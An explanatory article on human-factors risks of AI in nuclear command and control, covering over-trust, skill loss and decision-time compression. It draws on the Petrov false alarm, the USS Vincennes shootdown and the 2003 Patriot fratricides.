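# Human-factors risks of AI in nuclear decision-making: over-trust, poor training, skill loss and shortened decision time

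## How nuclear decisions are made and where AI enters them

The human-factors risks of AI in nuclear decision-making are the ways it can worsen people's judgment about whether a nuclear attack is under way and how to respond. Human factors is the study of how people work with machines. Nuclear-armed states are bringing AI into early warning, intelligence analysis and response planning, and several have pledged that a human will make any decision to launch. That pledge does not ensure that the person can judge well when nearly everything they know about the attack has come through a machine.

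AI in nuclear decision-making carries four human-factors risks. Over-trust means that people rely on a machine's assessment more than its accuracy warrants. Poor training leaves operators without a working knowledge of what the system can do, where it fails and what to do when it fails. Skill loss, or skill degradation, means that after a machine takes over a task, the people who used to do it can no longer do it unaided. Shortened decision time, or decision-time compression, means that leaders have fewer minutes between a warning and the last useful moment for a decision, or that procedure takes up the minutes they need for thought. These risks make one another worse, because an officer who can no longer read raw sensor data, or who has only two minutes, cannot check the machine's assessment.

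### From launch to order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors and links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and send orders. The American system has grown piecemeal since the 1950s. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) counts more than 250 components, including satellites, radars, command posts, aircraft and ordinary telephone lines.

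If a missile is launched from a silo in Russia, infrared sensors on satellites detect the heat of its exhaust within minutes, while the engines still burn. Later, as the missile coasts through space, ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom track it. Software screens the signals first. According to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), the system compares them with preset thresholds, such as for the strength of a heat source or the shape of a trajectory, and automatically generates an alert when a signal exceeds one. Other programs calculate where and when each weapon will land.

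Warning crews then judge whether the alert is genuine. American crews rely on independent confirmation, which is a second warning from a sensor or analysis with different causes of error. Satellites detect heat and radars detect reflected radio waves, so few faults can cause false warnings in both. Saltini and colleagues write that an alert goes out only when at least two independent sensor systems detect the threat. However, Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, writes that indications from the main warning satellites alone might be enough to wake the president.

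A second sensor matters because nuclear attacks are so rare that even a very good sensor can give far more false alarms than true ones. Assume, purely for illustration, that the base rate (the chance of an attack on a given day before any new evidence comes in) is 1 in 100,000, and that a sensor catches 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over 100,000 days, it would produce about 100 false alarms and one true one, so an alert would be right about 1 per cent of the time. If a second sensor of the same quality also gives an alert, and its errors have wholly separate causes, the chance of a real attack rises to about 91 per cent. If the two share a fault, or if one piece of software processes both feeds and misreads both, the chance can stay close to 1 per cent. Merging data from many sensors is the job most often proposed for AI in early warning, so it matters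 whether the merged data still contain independent evidence from each sensor.

The remaining steps depend on people. Officers at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon open a series of conferences over secure lines. In the first ones, participants assess the warning data. If the evidence of an attack grows stronger, a missile attack conference follows with the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters in Nebraska responsible for nuclear forces. Participants follow a script so that they convey the essential facts quickly and someone records each decision.

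The president alone can authorise nuclear use. A military aide who is always nearby carries the "football", a briefcase with war plans and secure communications equipment. The president proves his identity with codes from a card, the "biscuit", and picks a strike option. Some options are prepared in advance, and STRATCOM's planners can tailor others to the crisis, including limited strikes.

The Pentagon centre and STRATCOM turn the choice into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted code. They send it by several routes at once, including very-low-frequency radio, which reaches submerged submarines. Two operators must verify the message and act on it together. Commanders can recall bombers but have no way to recall a land-based missile after launch.

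The time available for these steps depends on where the attack comes from. Hays gives 15 to 30 minutes of warning for intercontinental missiles and "only minutes" for submarine-launched or hypersonic ones. No government publishes a schedule for the individual steps, so the breakdown below uses assumed round figures for a 30-minute flight from a Russian silo and a 15-minute flight from a submarine well off the American coast.

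| Step | Land-based missile | Submarine-launched missile |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Crews obtain radar confirmation and assess the warning | 8 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Officials convene and brief the president | 3 minutes | 2 minutes |
| The president decides | 12 minutes | 2 minutes |
| The order goes out, crews verify it, missiles leave | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |

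The president has whatever time the other steps leave. This roughly equals the decision window, the time between a warning reaching the decision-maker and the last moment a decision can take effect. If an intercontinental missile arrived after 15 minutes, the lower end of Hays's range, the other steps in the first column would take up the whole flight, leaving no decision window.

The deadline comes partly from the speed of incoming missiles and partly from policy, because it applies only if the president wants the option of launch under attack, which means firing nuclear weapons after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. (Hays calls this "launch on tactical warning" and uses "launch under attack" for a reply after the first detonations.) A president who waits may lose the land-based missiles, whose locations are known. Submarines at sea would survive, so a president willing to respond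 with those alone could take far longer to decide. American plans include elements of firing before impact, firing after the first detonations, and waiting out the whole first strike, and the United States deliberately keeps other states uncertain about which it would choose.

Much less is public about other countries. According to Saltini and colleagues, Russia, like the United States, runs a vast, decades-old system of several hundred linked nodes under a single decision-maker. China has a much simpler system with little Cold War hardware to refit, so it can install new technology faster. Missiles would travel the same distance in either direction, so Russian leaders who feared an American attack would have about as much time to decide as American leaders would in the reverse case.

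### Present uses, plans and secrets

This chain has used automation since at least the 1950s, when the SAGE air-defence network used large computers to process radar data and guide interceptors towards Soviet bombers. By the 1970s, warning satellites automatically sorted missile plumes from background clutter. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes the AI now used in missile warning as a rule-based system that identifies a launch and its trajectory by fixed criteria and passes the result to human operators for validation. Security planners have preferred such systems because their reasoning is predictable and can be checked. Pathfinder, a more recent program at the joint US-Canadian North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture.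 Operators previously had separate, unconnected systems.

Software is also used closer to the decision itself. Saltini and colleagues list programs that characterise a threat from raw sensor feeds, track the readiness of nuclear forces, lay out options and their consequences for leaders at STRATCOM and NORAD, and compose the launch message once a human has decided. Some of these fit the definition of an AI decision-support system, which is software that analyses data and offers an assessment or recommendation that a human may accept or reject. It is not public how many of them use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of receiving them from a programmer.

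Experts disagree on whether modern AI has already entered nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Saltini and colleagues think it "highly likely" that integration has begun. They cite General Anthony Cotton's statement, as head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), that AI is central to modernising NC3, and the work that OpenAI and Anthropic have each begun with the US nuclear weapons laboratories or the agency that oversees them. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), by Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, finds no evidence that any nuclear state intends to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. The laboratory projects are weak evidence against Shanahan's view, because they involve helping weapons scientists or testing models for dangerous nuclear knowledge, and neither puts AI in a warning centre. Cotton's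 2025 Senate testimony is harder to reconcile with it, because he said STRATCOM "will use" AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making".

Two accounts from 2026 suggest that the United States intends to use AI in nuclear operations but is moving slowly. Hays reports that the country has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command, control and communications. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although some nuclear projects continue, for example in cybersecurity.

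The announced plans mostly concern sensors. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to help the US Space Force discard false missile tracks by their speed, shape and altitude. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, asked companies for tools that would turn scattered sensor data into a constantly updated picture of space and missile threats. According to the request, quoted in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026), existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects". Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior officers also see a key role for AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. These projects are for missile defence rather than nuclear command as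 such, but missile defence and nuclear warning share sensors, and a picture built to aim interceptors could also reach the people who advise the president.

Secrecy limits any public account of how AI is used in nuclear decisions. The Pentagon's rules for certifying systems for nuclear use are classified, as Hays notes, and Saltini and colleagues say they had to infer part of their account from hints in official documents. Outsiders do not know which models a warning crew uses, how often those models err, or how many hours the crew practises without them.

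### How close to the launch decision

The term "AI in the nuclear enterprise" covers both a program that predicts when a pump will fail and one that estimates whether missiles are on their way, and treating them alike confuses the debate. Hays grades the uses by what an error could cause. Apart from letting software launch weapons by itself, Hays rates two uses as the riskiest: automated threat assessment by opaque models that cut into human decision time, and advice in a fast-moving crisis that people treat as authoritative because time is short. Tools that sort and rank information in command centres, and so shape what leaders see, fall in the middle. Equipment monitoring, maintenance schedules and training simulators carry the least risk.

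The need for AI is also clearest in maintenance. TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years* reported in August 2026 that the US Air Force keeps the missiles' records in some 60 disconnected systems and wants a single AI interface to them. A wrong answer from that interface might ground a missile or leave a fault in place, but it would not start a war.

The risk of using AI in intelligence analysis is harder to judge. An analyst's summary of an adversary's troop movements is several steps away from any launch, and the Pentagon already uses AI for such work, including in its operations against Iran. Shanahan thinks this indirect route is underestimated. Estimates written with AI shape what leaders believe going into a crisis, and leaders may not know that AI was involved. This seems right, and it affects the arithmetic above, because intelligence that an attack is likely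 leads everyone who later looks at an ambiguous alert to assume a higher base rate. Each error would be more dangerous if AI were used directly in warning and attack assessment, but its use in intelligence is further along and less closely watched.

### A warning officer and her screen

An officer on night shift at a warning centre might see an infrared satellite image on her screen beside the software's reading of it: three missiles, probability 94 per cent. The basic terms of human-factors research all describe ways her use of the software can go right or wrong.

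Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, even against other evidence. An operator makes an error of commission when she acts on wrong advice, such as by reporting an attack because of a false AI alert even though the radar shows nothing. She makes an error of omission when she fails to act because the machine gave no alert, such as by overlooking the plumes of real missiles in an image. In a nuclear setting, the first error can start a war in response to an attack that never happened. The second can leave a country unable to respond before impact, though it would still have its submarines.

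Algorithm aversion is the opposite of over-trust: a person rejects a machine's correct advice in favour of their own judgement. For example, an officer who saw the software raise two false alarms last month might dismiss a genuine alert as a third. Simply urging officers to be sceptical therefore replaces one error with another. They need calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system is in each situation. An officer might rely on the system for a single launch from a known test site, where it has a long record, but doubt it when sunlight strikes high cloud or the missile type is new. To do that, she needs to know where the system is weak, which requires someone to have measured its reliability in those conditions.

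How much is left for her to do depends on the design. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens set out the standard scheme in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They divide a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. Designers can automate each function separately and to a different degree. For decisions and actions the three authors use a ten-level scale:

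- At level 1 the computer gives no help.
- At levels 2 to 4 it offers all the alternatives, then a short list, then a single suggestion.
- At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
- At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto before it acts.
- At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and informs the human afterwards: always at level 7, on request at level 8, and at level 9 only if its own program so determines.
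- At level 10 it acts and ignores the human.

At level 2, the officer's screen might show a menu with three options: report an attack, ask for a radar check, or dismiss the alert. At level 4, the screen would highlight one of them as the recommended choice. At level 5, the system would complete an attack report and send it if she pressed "confirm". At level 6, the report would go to the Pentagon in thirty seconds unless she stopped it.

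Having a human in the loop means that the system cannot act until a person approves, which rules out level 6 and above on this scale. It does not limit automation of the first two functions, acquiring and analysing information. Engineers could automate these almost completely, so that the officer never sees the infrared image and only reads "three missiles, 94 per cent". She would still be in the loop, but her approval would add little because she would have nothing to compare the number with. Most of the AI that the Pentagon has announced for warning belongs to these two functions, so a rule requiring human approval before the system acts does not restrict it.

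### The case for AI

The best argument for giving warning crews AI support is that it can help where people are weak. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) starts with overload. Satellites and radars collect ever more data, and analysts may be unable to work through it fast enough in a crisis. Software can merge the feeds, bring the few suspicious tracks to the top, and compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches. It can also flag faulty sensors by detecting odd patterns in their readings, which is useful because technical failures caused several past nuclear false alarms. Unlike people, it applies the same criteria at the end of a night shift as at the beginning.

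Better data might also change how leaders decide. Hays suggests that clearer warning could leave time for longer conferences with more participants, although others dispute whether AI gains any time. Shanahan thinks the risks of faster decisions and less human involvement probably outweigh the benefits, but he grants that AI could make relations between nuclear powers more stable by improving early warning and the tracking of adversary forces.

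The gains are most believable for narrow questions with many past examples, such as whether a hot spot is a rocket or a reflection. They are weaker for broader questions, such as whether a launch is an attack, which require an understanding of the political and military situation that, as Agahi points out, AI systems may lack. Developers can train a system on many recorded test flights and space launches, but there is no recorded nuclear missile attack, so nobody can measure how well the system would recognise one. More accurate software also does not necessarily make the team using it more accurate. If the software errs once in ten years, most officers will never see an error during their posting and will have good reason to expect each new alert to be correct.

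### Why the evidence comes from other settings

There is no public record of AI failing inside a nuclear command system, but this is weak evidence of safety because so much is classified. Even declassifying every file would not show how a crew behaves when the alarm is true, because no state has ever come under attack by nuclear missiles and every warning of one has been false. Errors of omission have therefore had no chance to occur. Exercises only partly fill this gap. Shanahan writes that no present model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command enterprise in a real crisis, and calls wargames crucial but insufficient.

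Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence: nuclear false alarms from the decades before machine learning, accidents with automated air defences, experiments in which volunteers or officers receive advice from a machine, and the experience of doctors, pilots and programmers who have worked with one for years. How far this evidence applies depends on how closely these people's situations resemble the warning officer's. She has minutes to look for a kind of attack that no one has ever seen, and nobody can undo her worst mistakes. A doctor reading scans, by contrast, gets hundreds of cases and learns how many of them turned out. But the officer also has colleagues, a set procedure and a second sensor, which may catch an error that a volunteer working alone in a laboratory would miss, unless the colleagues all rely on the same system.

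## Petrov in 1983 and the USS Vincennes in 1988: when people overrule the machine

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, Soviet computers signalled that five American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He was right, and since the story became public in the 1990s, people who want a human between a warning system and a nuclear launch have often cited him. In July 1988, however, the crew of an American cruiser, the USS Vincennes, would have done better to check their computers. They shot down an Iranian airliner that they took for a fighter diving at them, although the ship's computers were correctly tracking it as it climbed.

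### The alarm at Serpukhov-15

Petrov worked in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Oko, a group of satellites that watched American missile fields. Almost no documents about Soviet false alarms are public, so Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, relies mostly on memoirs, semi-official histories and interviews. According to Podvig, a computer processed the satellite data and raised alarms automatically, but operators could also look at the sensor images.

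Petrov told several journalists that a siren howled and the word "launch" lit up on a red screen. According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), the system rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". It then signalled four more launches, and the message changed from "launch" to "missile strike". The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. But the operators could not see any missiles in the satellite picture, and Petrov reported a false alarm. Investigators later traced the alarm to sunlight reflected off cloud tops, which the software should have filtered out.

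Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alert. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) recounts that his training had led him to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack, but the screen showed five. The system had entered service only nine months earlier and was known for false alarms. Petrov knew its weaknesses better than most officers because he spent most of his time fine-tuning its software, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2019). He also thought a surprise attack unlikely, even though relations with Washington were very bad and a Soviet jet had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks before. Finally, the alert looked too good to him, because a detection had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checks and he was not sure that one could pass them all in those circumstances.

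Radar's contribution is less clear. Russia Matters lists the fact that Soviet ground radars had detected no missiles among Petrov's reasons. But Physics Today notes that these radars would have picked up the missiles only minutes after the satellites did, and Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* says he decided less than five minutes after the alert began. If that timing is right, the radars probably could not have detected anything yet, and the lack of detections could support his judgement only after he had reported it. The BBC also mentions "satellite radar operators" who told him they had registered no missiles. These may be the people who checked the satellite picture in Podvig's account. Under Petrov's instructions, they were a support service, and he was to decide based on the computer's readings.

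Accounts also differ on whether Petrov stopped the alert from reaching Moscow. The BBC writes that he decided not to report the launches to his superiors, and the Arms Control Association repeats his later statement that he refused to pass the alert on. Podvig concludes that the computer had already sent the alert up the whole chain to the General Staff, and that Petrov added his assessment that it was false. Russia Matters agrees that the alert had already been sent. Podvig's version is more plausible because it fits his findings about how the system normally handled alarms, and because the BBC itself reports that Petrov telephoned army headquarters to report a malfunction. In this version, Petrov was one of several people judging the alert rather than the only safeguard.

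Petrov sounded surer than he was. According to the Sun Journal, he told his superiors "in a firm voice" that there was no attack, yet years later he put the odds at 50-50. He told Shuster (2017), in *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War*, that he did not want to be responsible for starting a third world war. His report was therefore partly a decision about which mistake would be worse, though his superiors may have taken it for a purely technical finding.

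It is doubtful that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. In peacetime, Soviet missile forces physically could not carry out a launch order until the leadership issued a "preliminary command", which opened the communication channels for sending it. Even then, the General Staff would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Podvig argues that the preliminary command was the most serious step anyone would have taken that night, finds no evidence that the General Staff considered even this, and calls the danger "somewhat exaggerated". The archives are closed, so the lack of evidence proves little, but the procedures are a strong reason to doubt the BBC's statement that retaliation would have been almost certain.

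Other Soviet officers were also used to errors. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training program on the live computer during a demonstration for a visiting party official. An apparent missile attack from China showed up at every higher command centre, and the army command centre called off the alarm about seven minutes before the projected impact. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty missile-force command centres an order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed. Podvig thinks this low trust made the system safer. It did so only because every alarm was false, since officers who ignore a mistaken alert order might also ignore a real one.

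### What one alarm is worth

The earlier arithmetic on false alarms can be taken further to show which of Petrov's reasons were good ones. Suppose that a detector catches 99.9 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. (These figures and the others below are invented, because the real ones are secret.) An alarm is then about 10,000 times as likely on a day with an attack as on a day without one. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an attack after the alarm are the odds before it multiplied by that ratio:

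odds after = odds before × (chance of the alarm if there is an attack ÷ chance of the alarm if there is none)

If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm is right about 1 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example. If a crisis raises the daily chance to one in a thousand, an alarm from the same detector is right about 91 per cent of the time, or odds of 10 to 1. The table adds a second sensor of the same quality.

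| Evidence | Chance of attack, ordinary day | Chance of attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 1% | 91% |
| Two alarms, fully independent | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Two alarms, where the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 2% | 95% |
| One alarm, while a second sensor able to see the attack shows nothing | about 0.001% | 1% |

The third row matters most if the second opinion comes from an AI model that analyses the same satellite feed or learned from the same recordings. Even rare shared errors make agreement between two sensors much less reliable. If the second sensor repeats only one in a hundred of the first one's false alarms, then when both raise an alarm on an ordinary day, they are right only half the time, compared with 99 per cent if their errors are independent.

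A second sensor can also show that nothing has happened. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) argues that this has been the most important job of American warning satellites, and recounts that none of them showed a launch during a false warning in 1979. In the table, the probability that a crisis alarm is real falls from 91 per cent to 1 per cent if a good second sensor detects nothing. But this is only informative if the sensor could have seen the attack. A ground radar cannot detect missiles that are still below its horizon. The size of the attack matters too. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, judged that the system could detect a massive attack but was not reliable for individual launches, so the absence of a warning would be good evidence against a massive attack but poor evidence against an individual launch.

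On these numbers, Oko's newness was an excellent reason for doubt. False alarms reached the General Staff with some regularity, so one day in 10,000 is far too low an estimate. If Oko gave a false alarm on one day in 100, an alarm would be right only about 9 per cent of the time, even in the crisis. The "highest" reliability rating was also much weaker evidence than it seemed, because it described how well the signal had passed the system's own checks. If these checks all used data from one satellite, a reflection that passed one could pass the rest.

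The number of missiles was good evidence of a false alarm only if Petrov's briefings were right. Suppose that one real attack in a hundred would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few. Seeing five would then divide the odds of a real attack by 50, reducing its probability in the crisis case from 91 per cent to about 17. But if American planners had decided to open with a few missiles aimed at the Soviet leadership, Petrov would have dismissed a real attack by reasoning this way.

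### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus with 290 people on board, took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. Iranian military aircraft also used the airport. The ship carried Aegis, then the most advanced American system for tracking aircraft and guiding missiles against them. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his findings and his superiors' comments. Fogarty had tapes of Aegis's second-by-second measurements, but they did not show what the captain and his closest advisers had called up on their own screens.

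Aegis detected the airliner at 47 nautical miles, and the ship's missiles hit it about seven minutes later. Captain Will Rogers learned of a possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and for most of that time he was busy with the gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship turned sharply at high speed to aim another, throwing books and equipment to the floor. General George Crist, Fogarty's superior, estimated that the captain really had less than a minute to decide.

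The misidentification started with a transponder, the device on an aircraft that answers radio signals with a code. Civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III codes, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Flight 655 sent the Mode III code 6760 throughout, the only code that Aegis linked to it. But the sailor responsible for identification was also using a separate unit that he had to adjust by hand to follow a moving aircraft. He left it aimed near the airport for almost 90 seconds, and it probably picked up a Mode II code from a military plane on the ground. The crew associated that code with Iranian F-14 fighters, and the sailor announced an F-14. Another crew member then added the label "F-14" to the aircraft's symbol on the large screens.

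The crew had reason to find this believable. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend. In the previous month, American ships in the area had challenged aircraft by radio 150 times, and 125 of those challenges were to Iranian military planes and only two to airliners. More than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf every week, but the crews had little to do with most of them. Both their experience and the intelligence reports suggested that an aircraft that came close was likely to be military.

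One officer stood up and called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. Rogers had told his headquarters that he would fire at 20 nautical miles, but he held off at that distance because the ship had picked up no fighter radar. Then the petty officer who relayed aircraft information began reporting, and eventually shouting, that the contact was descending and speeding up. The large screens could not show altitude, but a small text display in front of the captain's chief adviser on air defence did. The adviser repeated the report to Rogers without looking at the display, and later told the inquiry, "I had no reason to doubt them."

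| | Aegis data just before firing | What crew members reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,000 to 13,000 feet, climbing | about 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 380 to 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder code | Mode III, 6760 | Mode II, 1100, and Mode III, 6675 |

The inquiry never fully explained the reports of a descent. Fogarty suggested that the petty officer had read out the decreasing distance to the aircraft and others had heard it as altitude, or that he had confused the two numbers himself. Navy medical specialists thought that, under stress and convinced he was watching an F-14, he had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. They called this "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty traced the figure of 7,800 feet to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

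The US Navy's chief historian has a different explanation. According to Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, Rogers asked about the contact by its first track number, 4474. The computer had since given the airliner another number and reassigned 4474 to an American jet descending towards its carrier, so the answer Rogers got, that 4474 was descending at 450 knots, described the jet. Fogarty had ruled out a mix-up because no two aircraft held the airliner's new number at once, but Rogers could still have asked about the old one. Fogarty's own timeline gives Cox some support. It shows that about two minutes before the missiles hit, an operator briefly called up track 4474, by then an aircraft 110 nautical miles away flying at 448 knots, almost exactly the speed the crew gave for the airliner. If Cox is right, the system's design was partly to blame, because it reused a track number while people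 were still using it.

### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

Even before the report came out, TIME wrote that the blame had fallen on the men rather than the machines. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) goes further, stating that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output. It presents the incident as a case of harm from algorithm aversion.

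The investigation does not show that the crew overruled a correct identification by Aegis. Aegis could not tell one type of aircraft from another, and its radar operators could not judge an aircraft's size. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that identification was "still a matter for human judgment". The first entry for the track was "unknown, assumed enemy". A steady climb and a Mode III code fit an airliner, but an attacker could also use Mode III. Aegis provided accurate measurements, from which a calm crew might have worked out that the plane was probably an airliner. Fogarty wrote only that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on these measurements alone. Rogers and his adviser did not reject the measurements. They relied on what colleagues told them, and their shared screen labelled the plane with the crew's own mistaken identification.

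In the US Department of Defense file, Crist and Crowe disagreed about how much the mistaken reports that the airliner was descending mattered. Crist thought the last of them "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought they probably made no difference, because an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield was closing at five or six miles a minute and ignoring every warning. Crowe had publicly defended the ship from the start. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that he had at first said the airliner was diving, overstated its speed and placed it outside its air corridor.

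Events aboard the frigate USS Sides are better evidence against Crowe's view. The Sides was about 18 miles away with a less advanced radar. Its captain, David Carlson, saw the aircraft climb, detected no fighter radar, and got no reaction when he aimed his own missile radar at it, so he concluded that it was an airliner. According to Cox, Carlson did not pass this on because he assumed that the Vincennes, with Aegis, had better information. Excessive trust in a machine therefore played a part in the disaster by keeping Carlson from sharing his correct judgment.

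### What an AI-supported post would keep

Petrov would have reported an attack if he had followed a rule to trust the machine, but a rule to distrust it would not have helped the passengers of Flight 655. People continue to make both kinds of mistake, trusting a system that is wrong and overruling one that is right. In 2003, for example, crews of American Patriot missile batteries fired on friendly aircraft that their system had misidentified. Petrov succeeded because of the particular conditions in which he worked, some of which AI would change.

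Petrov expected errors from a system that was nine months old. An officer using an AI model that had been right for years would no longer expect them. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. The officer would face fewer false alarms but would be less ready when the model was wrong.

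Petrov also had evidence of his own, because he and his crew could compare the alarm with the satellite picture. A screen that showed only a merged probability would prevent that comparison. It would also hide whether the radar had found no missiles, which would be strong evidence against an attack, or had not yet had time to detect any. But access to the evidence is not enough. On the Vincennes, the correct altitude was on a small display in front of the right man, and he did not look at it. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised to modify the displays. A simple arrow showing that the aircraft was climbing might have helped more than any identification software.

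Petrov's knowledge of the software would be harder to reproduce with AI. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that people do not normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, and so cannot be certain that its assessment is correct. Petrov did not know what had caused the alarm that night either, but after a six-month investigation engineers were able to find the faulty filter and rewrite it. It may be harder to identify the cause of an error in a model that has learned its own rules, and to show that a repair works.

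Petrov also drew on knowledge from outside the system, namely that nobody was likely to start a nuclear war with five missiles. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) warn that automation is often brittle and cannot respond to the wider context as people can, but they also think that, used well, it could give leaders more time in a crisis. Time was the greatest difference between the two cases. Soviet procedure allowed the leadership to wait for explosions before responding, so if Petrov had wrongly dismissed a real attack, the Soviet Union would have lost some missiles but not the ability to retaliate. Rogers believed that he would lose his ship if he waited. An American president who wants to keep the option of launch under attack is closer to Rogers's position, and warning software cannot change that.

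The last condition was Petrov himself. He told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues, trained to give and obey orders, would have raised the alarm. If he was right about them, the outcome at his post depended on which officer was on duty.

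## The Patriot missile battery shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his jet. In the two Patriot shootdowns, the software was wrong and people accepted its output, whereas the crew of the Vincennes had misread accurate data. Much of the public evidence about the human role comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In 2004, the Army asked his team to explain what had happened.

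A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a van in which a small crew watches a screen. Software classifies each object the radar tracks by how it flies and by whether a transponder on it answers a coded "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator approves (level 5 on the ten-level scale of automation described earlier). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (level 6).

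In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a short-lived American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly, and the Army's first instructions in the 1980s told crews not to use the mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to control each step of an engagement. Patriot seemed to do well against Iraq's Scud missiles, and the Army came to rely on automatic operation.

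### The three incidents

Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend-or-foe (IFF) query, got no reply and fired in self-defence. Both men on board died instantly. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) names them as Kevin Main and David Williams.

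The inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The figures may measure different periods, such as the time since the track appeared and the time left once the software had classified it. The operating mode is also uncertain. The inquiry says the crew made its checks and then launched, which fits semi-automatic mode. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, write that in some of the incidents a person confirmed the engagement in that mode. But Hawley links both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode.

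The next day, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reports that the battery was preparing to fire. According to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, the pilot responded with an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) adds that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the battery on automatic. If so, nobody was watching the screen, and the crew had no part in the decision. This detail comes from only one military news site. An official quoted in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003) explained the crew's escape differently, saying that the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery. It remains unclear how the software classified the F-16.

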